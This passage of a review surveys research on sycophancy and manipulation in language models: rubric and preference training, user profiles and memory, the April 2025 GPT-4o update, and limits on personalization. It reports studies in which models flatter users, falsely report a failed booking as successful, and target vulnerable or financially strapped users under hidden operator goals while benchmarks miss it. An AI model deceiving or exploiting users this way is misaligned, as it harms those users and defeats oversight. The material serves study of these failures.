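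After 1,000 training steps, models trained on the 20 value rubrics showed unwarranted agreement in 39.9 percent of answers, compared with 36.9 percent for models trained on the opposite rubrics. The gap (2.95 points before rounding) was positive for all 20 values, largest for supportiveness at 5.98 points, and still widening when training stopped.

Nearly 3 points is a modest effect for such blunt rubrics. Many of the opposite rubrics also included instructions to punish deference, so they were not a neutral comparison. A judge with a neutral rubric produced 37.9 percent, so the value rubrics added only about 2 points over ordinary training. SycoDrift also contains no claims that are simply true, so a model that contradicted everybody would get a perfect score for avoiding unwarranted agreement. Some of the apparent benefit of the opposite rubrics could therefore be needless contradiction.

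The researchers chose the 20 values because they expected them to encourage sycophancy. Starting from 3,602 labels for values seen in real conversations, they had a model rate how likely each was to do so. They then tested 200 candidates on pairs of answers and picked from those that most often favored the sycophantic one. When they repeated the training with 20 values drawn at random, emphasizing some, such as self-expression or context-awareness, increased unwarranted agreement, while emphasizing others, such as realistic expectations or clinical precision, reduced it. The experiment therefore shows that training with a rubric can make a model more sycophantic, but not how often the rubrics in real use have that effect.

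It also only partly tests task-level alignment, because the judge applied one value to all 30,823 training requests. A rubric written for the caterer's plan could give the overdraft more weight than support, or less, as in the earlier comparison of two rubrics. The sycophancy comes from a criterion that doesn't fit the request or has too much weight.

### What a profile adds

For the third source, the team tested 14 models without further training, giving them the SycoDrift messages with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. Placing the user's own profile directly before the message increased unwarranted agreement by 6.97 points on average. It rose in every model, but by very different amounts.

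| Model | Unwarranted agreement without a profile | With the matching profile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 41% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5% | 8% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 0.2% | 0.5% |

The three models with the largest increases, GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all date from 2024, but the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro still showed an increase of about 9 points. The wording of the message mattered more than the profile. Without any profile, the models agreed wrongly with 34 percent of messages from users who signaled that they didn't want to be contradicted, and with 14 percent of those from users who invited criticism.

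Somebody else's profile changed little, so the text has to match the person writing. But the researchers chose the other profile to differ as much as possible in age, gender, occupation, politics and ethnicity, so this wrong-user control has the usual weakness that a similar stranger's profile might have had as much effect as the user's own.

Each message was also designed around a detail about its sender. If a message relies on the user's standing as a scientist, the matching profile confirms that standing and the mismatched one removes it. Real profiles are vaguer and seldom contain the fact that makes a false claim hard to challenge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues accept that their figures probably overstate what happens in ordinary use.

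The effect was weaker when a long conversation about math, science and coding separated the profile from the message, with unwarranted agreement only 2.4 points above the level without any context. That conversation alone lowered agreement by 1.5 points, so the length of the context did not cause the increase. Personal conversations without a profile raised it by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when they came from a different person. Social talk may make a model more accommodating whether or not it reveals anything about the user.

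### Evidence from real histories

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) used real conversations. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges asked a chatbot their everyday questions, 90 each on average. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong.

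| Model | Sycophantic without context | Change with a memory profile | Change with the full conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 points | +12 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 points | +2 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 points | +4 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | not significant | +25 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

A short summary of the user therefore had a much larger effect on three of the models than the conversation it summarized. But the summary came with an instruction to personalize, and Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction had more effect than the information about the user. Their other results fit this suspicion. In the two models they checked, sycophancy did not depend on how well the model understood the user's personality. Some models also became more agreeable after unrelated conversations with nothing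 about the user in them, Llama 4 Scout by 15 points and Gemini by 9.

Gemini 2.5 Pro changed most in this study and hardly at all in Meta's. The instruction to personalize could explain the difference, and so could the task, because there is more room for sympathy in advising on a quarrel than in responding to a false statistic. The starting points also differed, since Gemini already agreed with almost half of Meta's messages. If profiles barely affect a model on one kind of request, a developer can't assume the same will hold for another. A population also set the standard of right and wrong in the Reddit scenarios, and another community might have excused some of the posters.

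The same study shows that when no answer is correct, it can be hard to tell sycophancy from warranted personalization. Students compared explanations of policies on subjects such as taxes and immigration, written with and without their conversation history. When a model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, its explanations matched the student's views more closely, by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Jain and colleagues call this perspective sycophancy if it becomes excessive, but the same change would count as success on a user-level measure. Calling it unwarranted depends on specifying what the request required, such as a fair account of the alternatives.

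Memory systems, which store facts about a user and retrieve them later, can also over-personalize, meaning they use personal information where it doesn't belong. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 1,700 questions covering three faults: bringing up irrelevant memories, giving nearly the same answer to different questions, and sycophancy. Adding memory lowered the models' overall scores by 26 to 61 percent. More than three quarters of the questions concern the first two faults, so the overall scores are weak evidence about sycophancy.

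The separate sycophancy scores are more informative. On a scale where 100 means full resistance to a user's false factual claims, GPT-4o-mini fell from 81 without memory to between 38 and 44 with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 89 to between 56 and 62. As in SycoDrift, a language model wrote the false claims to suit the user's profile. Other questions tested whether the model would pretend to remember events the user had never mentioned, and GPT-4o-mini's score on these fell from 68 to between 22 and 27. Hu and colleagues found that memory systems return stored facts even when they are irrelevant to the question, and that models then give those facts more than twice as much attention as the question.

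Some sycophancy needs no stored information. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, showed seven models the same Reddit posts twice, once as a story about somebody else and once as the user's own. Between 28 and 46 percent of the critical judgments the models made in response to the first version disappeared in the second. The researchers asked for an evaluation only in the first version, which may explain part of the difference.

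Adding that the user had recently felt sad, lonely or distressed made most models withhold judgment more. For Gemini, sycophancy about interpersonal conflicts rose by 17 to 25 points when the model was told the user's emotional state. Many models gave no verdict rather than openly approving. Li and colleagues measured the judgment separately from the tone, which may rightly be gentler for a lonely person. The cause is also hard to classify, because loneliness might be a lasting fact in a user profile or part of today's situation. Either way, it doesn't change whether the person behaved badly.

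### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2. It wrote that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also wrote that user feedback can sometimes favor more agreeable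 answers and had probably amplified the shift.

The thumbs ratings are pooled feedback, so the target here is population-level. This case is consistent with the findings of both papers on preference data. OpenAI noted that the signal was often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it could do harm once it gained influence at the expense of a signal that rewarded other things.

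OpenAI was more cautious about memory. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse "in some cases", but wrote that "we don't have evidence that it broadly increases it". Later studies provide some evidence. In Meta's experiment, a matching profile raised GPT-4o's rate of unwarranted agreement from 28 to 46 percent. The experiment used a synthetic profile rather than ChatGPT's memory feature, and may not have tested the version OpenAI withdrew. The result makes it more plausible that memory contributed in April 2025, but doesn't show how much. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

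OpenAI missed the problem in testing for a related reason. It judged small user trials by ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and a model that has learned to please will do well on those measures. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and launched the model.

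Its first statement also promised more personalization, including a choice of default personalities, because one default can't suit everyone. That addresses a complaint about tone, but it wouldn't stop a model from telling the caterer that her plan is sound. The later evidence on profiles suggests that some kinds of personalization could make this more likely.

### A separate remedy for each source

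For preference data, Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting more representative raters and checking how often the preferred answer agrees with true, false and contested claims. Developers can then reweight the comparisons so that agreement doesn't earn reward where a correction is due. Shapira and colleagues would change the reward instead. On requests that contain a false belief, they subtract a penalty λ from every agreeing answer:

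λ = β · ln(m_agree / m_correct), or zero if this is negative

In the caterer's example, λ is 0.20, equal to the lead that the raters gave to agreement, and the share of agreeing answers stays at 20 percent. They prove that the penalty makes the smallest change to the trained policy, measured by KL divergence, that keeps agreement from rising. It doesn't remove the sycophancy that the model started with. It also requires a system that can recognize agreement and identify false beliefs. They haven't yet trained a model this way.

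Rubrics need an audit before training begins. A developer can read them for phrases that reward deference, then give the judge pairs of answers to a mistaken user and see which it rates higher. For the caterer's plan, the developer might add a rule that an encouraging tone gets no credit if the answer misses the overdraft. Cleaner preference data would not have helped in Meta's rubric experiment, because the training used only the requests from HH and Chatbot Arena, not people's choices between answers.

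A system with a user profile has to decide whether and how to use it each time it answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding the profile, or summarizing it differently, when a request calls for factual correction, and treating retrieved conversations with the same care. This is hard to do well. Hu and colleagues tried five ways of filtering or condensing memories. Some improved the over-personalization score by up to 20 percent but lowered performance on a test of useful memory by up to 8.5 percent. Others preserved useful memory but improved the over-personalization score by at most 6.7 percent, and none of the five came close to the score of a model without memory.

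Withholding a user's profile can't remove the sycophancy a model learned in training. Without a profile, GPT-4o Mini's rate of unwarranted agreement would fall from 62 percent to 41 percent, which is still high. Better training data or rubrics don't guarantee that a model will avoid sycophancy when it is given a profile. The two sources of sycophancy may not be fully independent. The four Claude models in Meta's study rarely agreed wrongly without a profile, and their rates rose by less than 1.3 points with one, so something in their training may protect against both. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly as insensitive to profiles and still agreed wrongly about half the time, so a good result on one measure doesn't predict a good result on the other.

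Any of these remedies can go too far. A penalty on all agreement, or a rubric that always rewards criticism, could lead a chatbot to dispute the caterer's correct statement that her customers pay after sixty days. A test of the remedy therefore has to include true claims as well as false ones.

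## Which of the three opens the way to manipulation?

Manipulation means changing what a person believes, wants or does by bypassing or exploiting their judgement. Suppose the caterer is considering an expensive loan. A chatbot that praises the loan because she already likes the idea is being sycophantic. A lender's chatbot that tells her whom it works for and explains the loan's real advantages is persuading her openly. If it notices that she is anxious about money and tells her that only signing today will let her sleep, it is manipulating her. Manipulation sometimes uses flattery too, but it moves her view towards somebody else's goal, while sycophancy usually leaves her view unchanged.

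*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between rational persuasion, which offers evidence that people can examine, and manipulation, which bypasses their reasoning. In nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side of a choice about public policy, investments or health supplements. The researchers instructed it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in one version and gave it only a hidden goal in another. In the policy conversations, 30.3 percent of its replies contained such a tactic with the instructions and 8.8 percent without them, but the researchers found no detectable difference in how often the two versions changed people's minds. Counting manipulative tactics therefore doesn't measure influence. A change of mind doesn't prove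 manipulation either, since a good argument could have caused it.

### Three routes

A system can become manipulative because developers train it on users' approval, because somebody uses its knowledge of a user to influence that user, or because developers optimize one message for its effect on everybody. These three causes don't correspond one-to-one with the three aims of alignment.

| Aim | How it can lead to manipulation | Who is at risk |
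|---|---|---|
| Task | The criteria reward changing a reader's mind without requiring honesty | The reader, who is often not the user |
| User | The system exploits a user's weaknesses to win approval, or changes the user's tastes | The user |
| Population | Training rewards whatever most people approve of, buy or click on | Everyone who sees the message, or a vulnerable minority |

User data adds a separate risk, because a profile that helps a chatbot serve the caterer would also help a lender's chatbot sell her a loan. The lender's chatbot would be serving the lender's goal, so this wouldn't be user-level alignment.

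### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had ordinary safety training. Other language models played the users, and their ratings of its replies served as the reward. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but its tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

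In another setting, users talked to a therapy chatbot about harmful urges, such as a wish to take drugs. The researchers made most users reward good advice and a vulnerable minority reward encouragement to act on the urge. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage them while still giving everyone else good advice. It distinguished them by background information in the conversation, which often hinted that they were gullible, but the result held without such hints.

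A tiny minority doesn't disappear in the average because the model can give each group a different answer. If the conversation reveals which group g a user belongs to, then

best average reward = Σ_g share(g) · (best reward obtainable from group g)

A group's share of the population affects how often it appears in training, but not which answer gets the highest reward from it. A reward averaged over the whole population can therefore train a model to treat individuals differently. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are safer in one respect. The model usually has no information about the rater, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general.

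Averages also make the result easy for testers to miss. Suppose the model encourages harm in 90 percent of its conversations with the vulnerable 2 percent and never with anyone else. The overall rate is 1.8 percent, and a benchmark whose questions contain no sign of vulnerability would not detect the behavior at all. When Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2 percent vulnerable users scored the same as before training.

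Two remedies worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety data, up to three quarters of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behavior but improved the benchmark scores. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and began talking users out of the trip, which is harder to detect.

The researchers reproduced the basic finding with larger models, up to 27 billion parameters. They didn't repeat it with real people, because that would have been costly and ethically difficult. The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeting if some users reward harmful replies. It doesn't show how many real users do. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is evidence that approval ratings can make a deployed model more flattering, but not that the model singled out vulnerable people.

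### A user's weakness and an operator's goal

Newer systems can target vulnerable people without any such training. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as customer-service assistants in 540 everyday scenarios. They recorded which of two options each model recommended, then gave it a hidden instruction to promote the other. In one scenario, an airline passenger who is short of money can take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. The assistant recommended the refund all 20 times without the instruction, but when instructed to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave her tight finances as the reason.

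Each customer message had a twin that differed in one sentence, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." The researchers counted how often replies used the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure to take the operator's option, and calculated

targeting = (rise caused by the goal among vulnerable customers) − (rise caused by the goal among their twins)

If the hidden goal raised the rate from 1 to 20 percent among customers short of money and from 1 to 10 percent among the others, targeting would be the difference between the two increases, or 10 points. Across nine open models, targeting averaged 10.4 points for customers short of money and 6.7 for those in distress. The models did not target customers who had nobody to ask, and they exploited customers who lacked knowledge slightly less than those who had it.

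Twelve of the 15 models targeted distress or money trouble, and general progress in models does not seem to fix this. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest Gemini tested, had effects of about 20 points. GPT-6.1-sol, by contrast, promoted the operator's option in at most 2.1 percent of replies. GPT-5.4-mini followed the instruction in 31.3 percent of replies but used money trouble less often than financial comfort. It told one customer who was short of money not to buy the seat selection it had been instructed to sell.

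Jiang and colleagues measured what the assistants wrote, not what customers did. They cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o advisers had a hidden objective. People's odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, but they still rated the advisers as helpful, so satisfaction ratings would not have revealed the problem.

### How much does tailoring add?

Knowing about a person may still add little to a system's ability to persuade them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of this. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive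 conversation.

The study tested three methods of personalization. The first put the person's initial view and reasons in the model's prompt. The second trained the model on conversations labeled with that information and nine further details, including age, gender and party. The third used a reward model to choose the most persuasive reply for that person. Together these methods added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect (95 percent interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

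| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Personalization | 0.43 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 |
| An instruction to give many facts, compared with a basic instruction to persuade | 2.29 |
| A reward model for persuasion, applied to open models | 2.32 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, compared with an older one of similar size | 3.50 |

This is strong evidence against the idea that most of political chatbots' influence comes from tailoring. But an average of 0.43 points could come from a shift of 21.5 points in 2 percent of people and none in the rest. Nothing in the experiments suggests such an extreme split, but we can't rule it out from the average alone. The models also used political and demographic facts, which are different from signs of distress.

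Some studies have found larger effects. In debates run by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 was more persuasive when it had personal information about people. Matz and colleagues found that messages matched to people's personalities or politics could outperform generic ones. In *Sensed but Not Told*, a study of 24 people, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) secretly gave a chatbot heart-rate and pupil measurements from a virtual-reality headset. People rated it 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale than a chatbot without the measurements. Across all conversations, including those after the researchers revealed the sensing, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 53 percent of conversations with the measurements and 26 percent without them. The sample is tiny, and the chatbot with the measurements was also told to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, so the effect may not come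 from the measurements alone.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people in the UK to decide on a budget for a fictional flood barrier. Participants read expert advice, then talked to an assistant that argued against it. A neutral assistant that didn't mention their background shifted confidence in the experts most. Explaining the same arguments through the person's job or hobbies reduced the shift by about 7 points, and so did adding praise and emojis. An assistant that did both was about as persuasive as the neutral one. The versions didn't detectably differ in their effect on decisions, and in each, 54 to 60 percent of those who had first approved the experts' budget went on to reject it. An assistant that says "Let me explain it based on your background" may put people on their guard, so covert tailoring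 could work differently.

The design of the comparison explains some of the conflict. Yazan and colleagues describe political experiments by Lin and colleagues in which personalization seemed the most effective strategy until a later experiment added a group without personalization and found no significant difference. The wrong comparison can also exaggerate the benefit, as in personalization benchmarks. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), donation appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both studies, while correctly personalized appeals beat generic ones in only one. Good comparisons are still rare, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that had explicitly implemented personalization.

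### One message for everybody

A system can mislead people without any information about them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were most persuasive when they packed conversations with checkable claims, but the changes that made them do this also tended to make the claims less accurate. Instructing the newer GPT-4o to give many facts lowered the share of its claims that were accurate from 78 to 62 percent. The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the persuasion, since telling one model to make up facts increased its inaccurate claims without making it more persuasive. Inaccuracy looks more like a side effect of producing so many claims, but people still get false information.

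In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied training on majority approval. Two small models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, 20 simulated people chose between versions, and training favored the majority's choice. After training, Llama-3.1-8B won more customers in the sales task, and the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28 to 2.60 percent. Disinformation in Qwen3-8B's social media posts rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent, although the models were told to stay truthful. Both increases started from low rates, and disinformation in Llama's posts fell. Real people preferred the trained Llama's pitches 56 percent of the time, so what it learned from simulated customers carried over to human ones.

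Majority approval is a population-level target, but a rubric can cause the same problem. Suppose the caterer asks a chatbot to write to her bank for a loan. Persuasiveness is a reasonable criterion for the letter, but if it carries nearly all the weight, the best-scoring letter may be one that deceives the loan officer by hiding the sixty-day payment delay. Testing only whether the caterer likes the letter would miss the deception, since she got what she asked for. A developer could reduce this risk with a rule that any misleading claim cancels the credit for persuasiveness.

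### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Most persuasion experiments pay people to discuss a chosen topic once. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built the chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters in three US states use it for four weeks to get used to it, then for eight more. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the person's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The rest used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

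| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Estimated shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

Lack of opportunity does not seem to be the main reason the hidden persuasion had so little effect. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people in the hidden-persuasion group never encountered it. But the estimated effect on those who did hear its arguments was still only 0.068 standard deviations, and people whose conversations offered more openings did not change their minds more. A passing remark is a weak form of persuasion, and the hidden attempts had a median of only 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

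The hidden-persuasion group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that tried harder to persuade users might influence them more, but at the risk of losing them.

The result makes it less likely that a subtle change to a chatbot's instructions could move public opinion far. It is weaker evidence about tailoring, because the chatbot used the person's opinion mainly to decide which side to argue. The study also covered only one political issue, and the researchers changed only the instructions, not the model's training. Hidden political persuasion has to wait for a relevant conversation, but someone who asks for advice about a loan or a divorce has already started one.

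### Trust and dependence

Personalization could also make people trust a chatbot more or rely on it more, which would leave them more open to later influence. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested for these effects in 992 people who discussed their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. For another, it had a summary of their answers to a long personal questionnaire, and for a control group it had no information about them.

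People felt closer to the chatbot each day and found it more competent and useful, but personalization made no detectable difference to these changes. It also didn't make them accept more impossible suggestions, report more intimate conversations or regret more of what they had shared. The researchers planned the study to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller ones.

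A few results did differ between the groups. After the first day, both personalized groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than the control group. The chatbot with memory had no stored memories yet, so the instruction to personalize may have caused this. Over the five days, the rate at which people disclosed personal details rose faster with this chatbot, although they didn't report more intimate conversations. Each disclosure gives the system more information to use.

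People in the control and memory groups also became less comfortable asking other people for advice, while the questionnaire group did not. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so it can't establish that chatbots caused the drop, and five days is too short to show whether people form a habit of dependence. In the eight-week experiment, hidden persuasion had a larger effect on people who already trusted the chatbot (0.060 standard deviations, compared with 0.021), but the difference could be due to chance.

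### When the system changes what people want

User-level alignment becomes unreliable as a goal if the system can change the preferences it serves. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate this with Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he came to believe in them. At each step, a system can show him such content or do nothing. Suppose it tries to maximize

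total reward = Σₜ (score of action t, as judged by Bob at time t)

Bob scores the first conspiracy video at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he scores every later one at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, showing him the videos scores higher from the third one on, and 30 videos total 2,800 points. The original Bob would have scored the same 30 videos at −3,000. Bob is truly satisfied by the end, but only because the system changed his preferences.

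Using only a user's original preferences doesn't solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns a personal reward model from a user called Charlie while he endorses unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot would keep encouraging those ways of thinking even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them, an effect the researchers call reward lock-in. They compared eight objectives, and each one either allowed undesirable influence or was so cautious that the system would often do nothing. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably without a theory of whether the earlier or later self's preferences count.

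The controls for user-level alignment would not detect such a change. Suppose a year of gentle feedback leaves the caterer unable to bear criticism. She now picks the gentle answer every time, on different days and for different requests, and her own history predicts her choices better than another user's does. These results show that the system fits her, but not that she is better off.

To find out, researchers would have to record people's preferences at the start, randomly assign each person to one of several systems for months, and compare how their preferences changed. They would also need to measure results that don't depend on the user's opinion of the chatbot, such as whether the caterer's business can still pay its bills.

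## Which should win when task, user and population disagree?

Developers can't run a months-long experiment before every design decision, so they need a rule for what a chatbot should do when the caterer's tastes, what her request requires and the majority's preference call for different answers.

### The case for the individual

Gârbacea argues that models should learn each person's preferences, because training on pooled preferences serves an "average user" who may not exist. She draws on Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no rule for combining individual rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. She accepts that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to reward models, and concludes from it only that no way of combining preferences is neutral.

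If 60 percent of raters like direct answers and 40 percent like caveats, training favors directness. The harm is greater for users who are in the minority on several points. Suppose three independent choices of style each split 60 to 40. Following the majority on all three fully suits only about 22 percent of users (0.6³), and about 6 percent (0.4³) get the opposite of what they want every time. Personalization could help these people without making anyone else's answers worse.

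Some of her examples support this argument better than others. Besides the engineer and the student, she compares a doctor with a patient, and a user in a hurry with one who is casually exploring. In each pair, the situation explains most of the difference, so a model that knew more about the request could serve both people without learning their individual tastes. Her better examples are people who ask for the same explanation, but some want formal notation and others want an analogy. She also cites gains of 15 to 30 percent on LaMP, but those need a control for topic before they count as evidence about individuals.

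Gârbacea answers six objections, including these three. Some say current models are good enough, and she replies that satisfied users have never tried the alternative. Others say personal models cost too much. She points to adapters, which are small sets of extra weights for each user, and to a system that serves thousands of adapters from one graphics processor. Others would improve general ability first, and she replies that a model that explains things at the wrong level has failed its user, whatever its benchmark scores.

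A fourth objection is that preferences are too unstable to learn from. She answers that some, such as communication style, are fairly stable, while others, such as how much detail someone wants, rightly change with circumstances, so a system should treat the two differently. This is a good answer, but it implies that much of what she calls preference belongs to the task.

She agrees that detailed profiles make manipulation easier, but argues that giving everyone the majority's answer also manipulates people, by making them more alike. She cites research in which extensive use of language models raised the number of essays that stayed neutral on a contested question by nearly 70 percent. That is a real drawback, but a shared default doesn't exploit anyone's particular weakness, so it isn't manipulation in the sense used here.

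The last objection is that nobody can audit or regulate a system that behaves differently for each user. Gârbacea calls this a false choice, since a system can vary its style while keeping the same standards of accuracy and safety. Whether her reply works depends on what those standards are and who sets them.

### What one user's preferences leave out

Korinek and Balwit (*Aligned with Whom?*, 2022) distinguish direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it also takes account of everyone it affects. In one of their examples, a man builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network. The system does what he wanted, but political polarization rises sharply, which harms other people.

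The same can happen with a single user. Suppose the caterer asks for a staff contract that lets her cancel waiters' shifts without pay. S_user depends only on her preferences and has no term for the waiters, so modeling her more accurately wouldn't help them.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions whether preferences are the right target even when the only aim is to benefit the user. It accepts them for narrow jobs such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how to weigh cost against quality. An assistant that helps somebody for years faces preferences that are incomplete, change over time and are sometimes unacceptable, so it should instead meet standards that fit its task and role. *Positive Alignment* (2026) gives the examples of a tutor, who should follow the professional ethics of teaching, and a mediator, who should be fair and impartial. A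 mediator that adapted its judgment to whichever party had the longer chat history would not be impartial.

These arguments support limits on personalization but don't show that everyone should get the same answer. The tutor can still use football examples for a student who likes football.

### Who sets the limits?

Several researchers propose personalization within limits. Guan and colleagues put universal values (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) above personal preferences. Ethical principles set the weights on the universal values, and user feedback sets the other weights.

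Their own examples show how hard it is to keep the two levels apart. When asked what happens after death, the system gives one user a biological account and another an answer based on scripture. Honesty was supposed to be the same for everyone, but the table of these answers lists "more empirical evidence" under honesty for the first user and "more biblical teachings" for the second.

In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) propose a three-tier framework that specifies who sets each kind of limit. A lower tier can't override a higher one.

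| Tier | What it covers | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Content that is very likely illegal, such as terrorist material | The company that provides the model |
| 2 | Optional rules, such as a house style or a duty to present several views | The model's provider or the company that builds an application on it |
| 3 | The user's own wishes | The user |

In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (2024), Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues keep this order and discuss what might justify the limits. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, for example, would allow any personalization that doesn't hurt others. They expect companies to set different limits. One might let users adapt a model to far-left or far-right values, while another might permit only centrist positions.

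Neither version requires a chatbot to be right. Missing an overdraft isn't illegal, so a company could let the caterer switch off corrections unless it had adopted a second-tier rule against that. But Gârbacea requires factual accuracy for everyone. She reserves personalization for behavior with "primarily internal effects", such as tone, and wants behavior that affects others to be the same for everyone. False reassurance about the plan would mainly hurt the caterer herself, though, so effects on others can't be the whole reason for correcting her. A better reason is that she asked for feedback on the plan, and good feedback would mention the overdraft.

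In the three-tier framework, legislators set the first tier and companies set the second, guided by anything from business ethics to profit. Kirk and colleagues leave open which principles companies should use. A company that learns its limits from raters may consult very few people. Kirk and colleagues report that five contractors supplied half the data in one well-known project, and about 20 workers supplied 80 percent in another. Limits learned from pooled comparisons also have the Borda count's sensitivity to which options raters happened to see. Gârbacea and *Positive Alignment* both call for public deliberation, which would bring in more people. If the participants still disagree afterward, somebody has to choose a counting rule.

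Models already settle such conflicts in different ways, and there is no agreed rule for doing so. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) gave six models social situations in which a local custom conflicts with a personal preference written by GPT-4o. For example, a guest would rather keep their shoes on in a home where the custom is to remove them. Llama and GPT allowed the preference most often, while Mistral almost always followed the custom, even when guest and host both preferred to ignore it. After further training to follow instructions, Llama allowed preferences more often and Mistral less often. Five of the six models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not describe the best current models.

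Borah and colleagues also asked people in five countries to judge situations, and participants agreed least when the situations were in their own culture. A developer who puts the population's norm above the user's wish therefore still has to decide which part of the population to follow. The models could match the majority's choice but not how divided people were (the correlation was at most 0.24).

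### When should a system leave the profile out?

Even if everyone agreed on the limits, a user profile can change answers that ought to stay the same. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models on questions that required no knowledge of the user. They used a factorial design, switching a user profile and a set of past conversations on and off separately. The profile had ten attributes, including age, health, emotional state and preferences. The conversations covered related subjects, but none contained the answer.

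They measured whether a model brought up irrelevant personal details, how many of the options useful to the user it mentioned, and how far it drifted towards the user's views. The table shows scores averaged across the 13 models, where 100 is best.

| | No user information | Profile | Past conversations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids irrelevant personal details | 100 | 51 | 95 | 54 |
| Mentions options useful to the user | 81 | 43 | 55 | 40 |
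| Resists sycophancy | 87 | 31 | 67 | 25 |

The profile hurt results more than the past conversations on every measure, and adding the conversations to the profile made little difference. The result in the second row is the most surprising, because that row counts only options that would have been useful to that particular person. Models seem to predict what someone of a given age or gender wants and leave out other options. Adding a profile also lowered accuracy on standard math and knowledge questions by up to 4.3 points.

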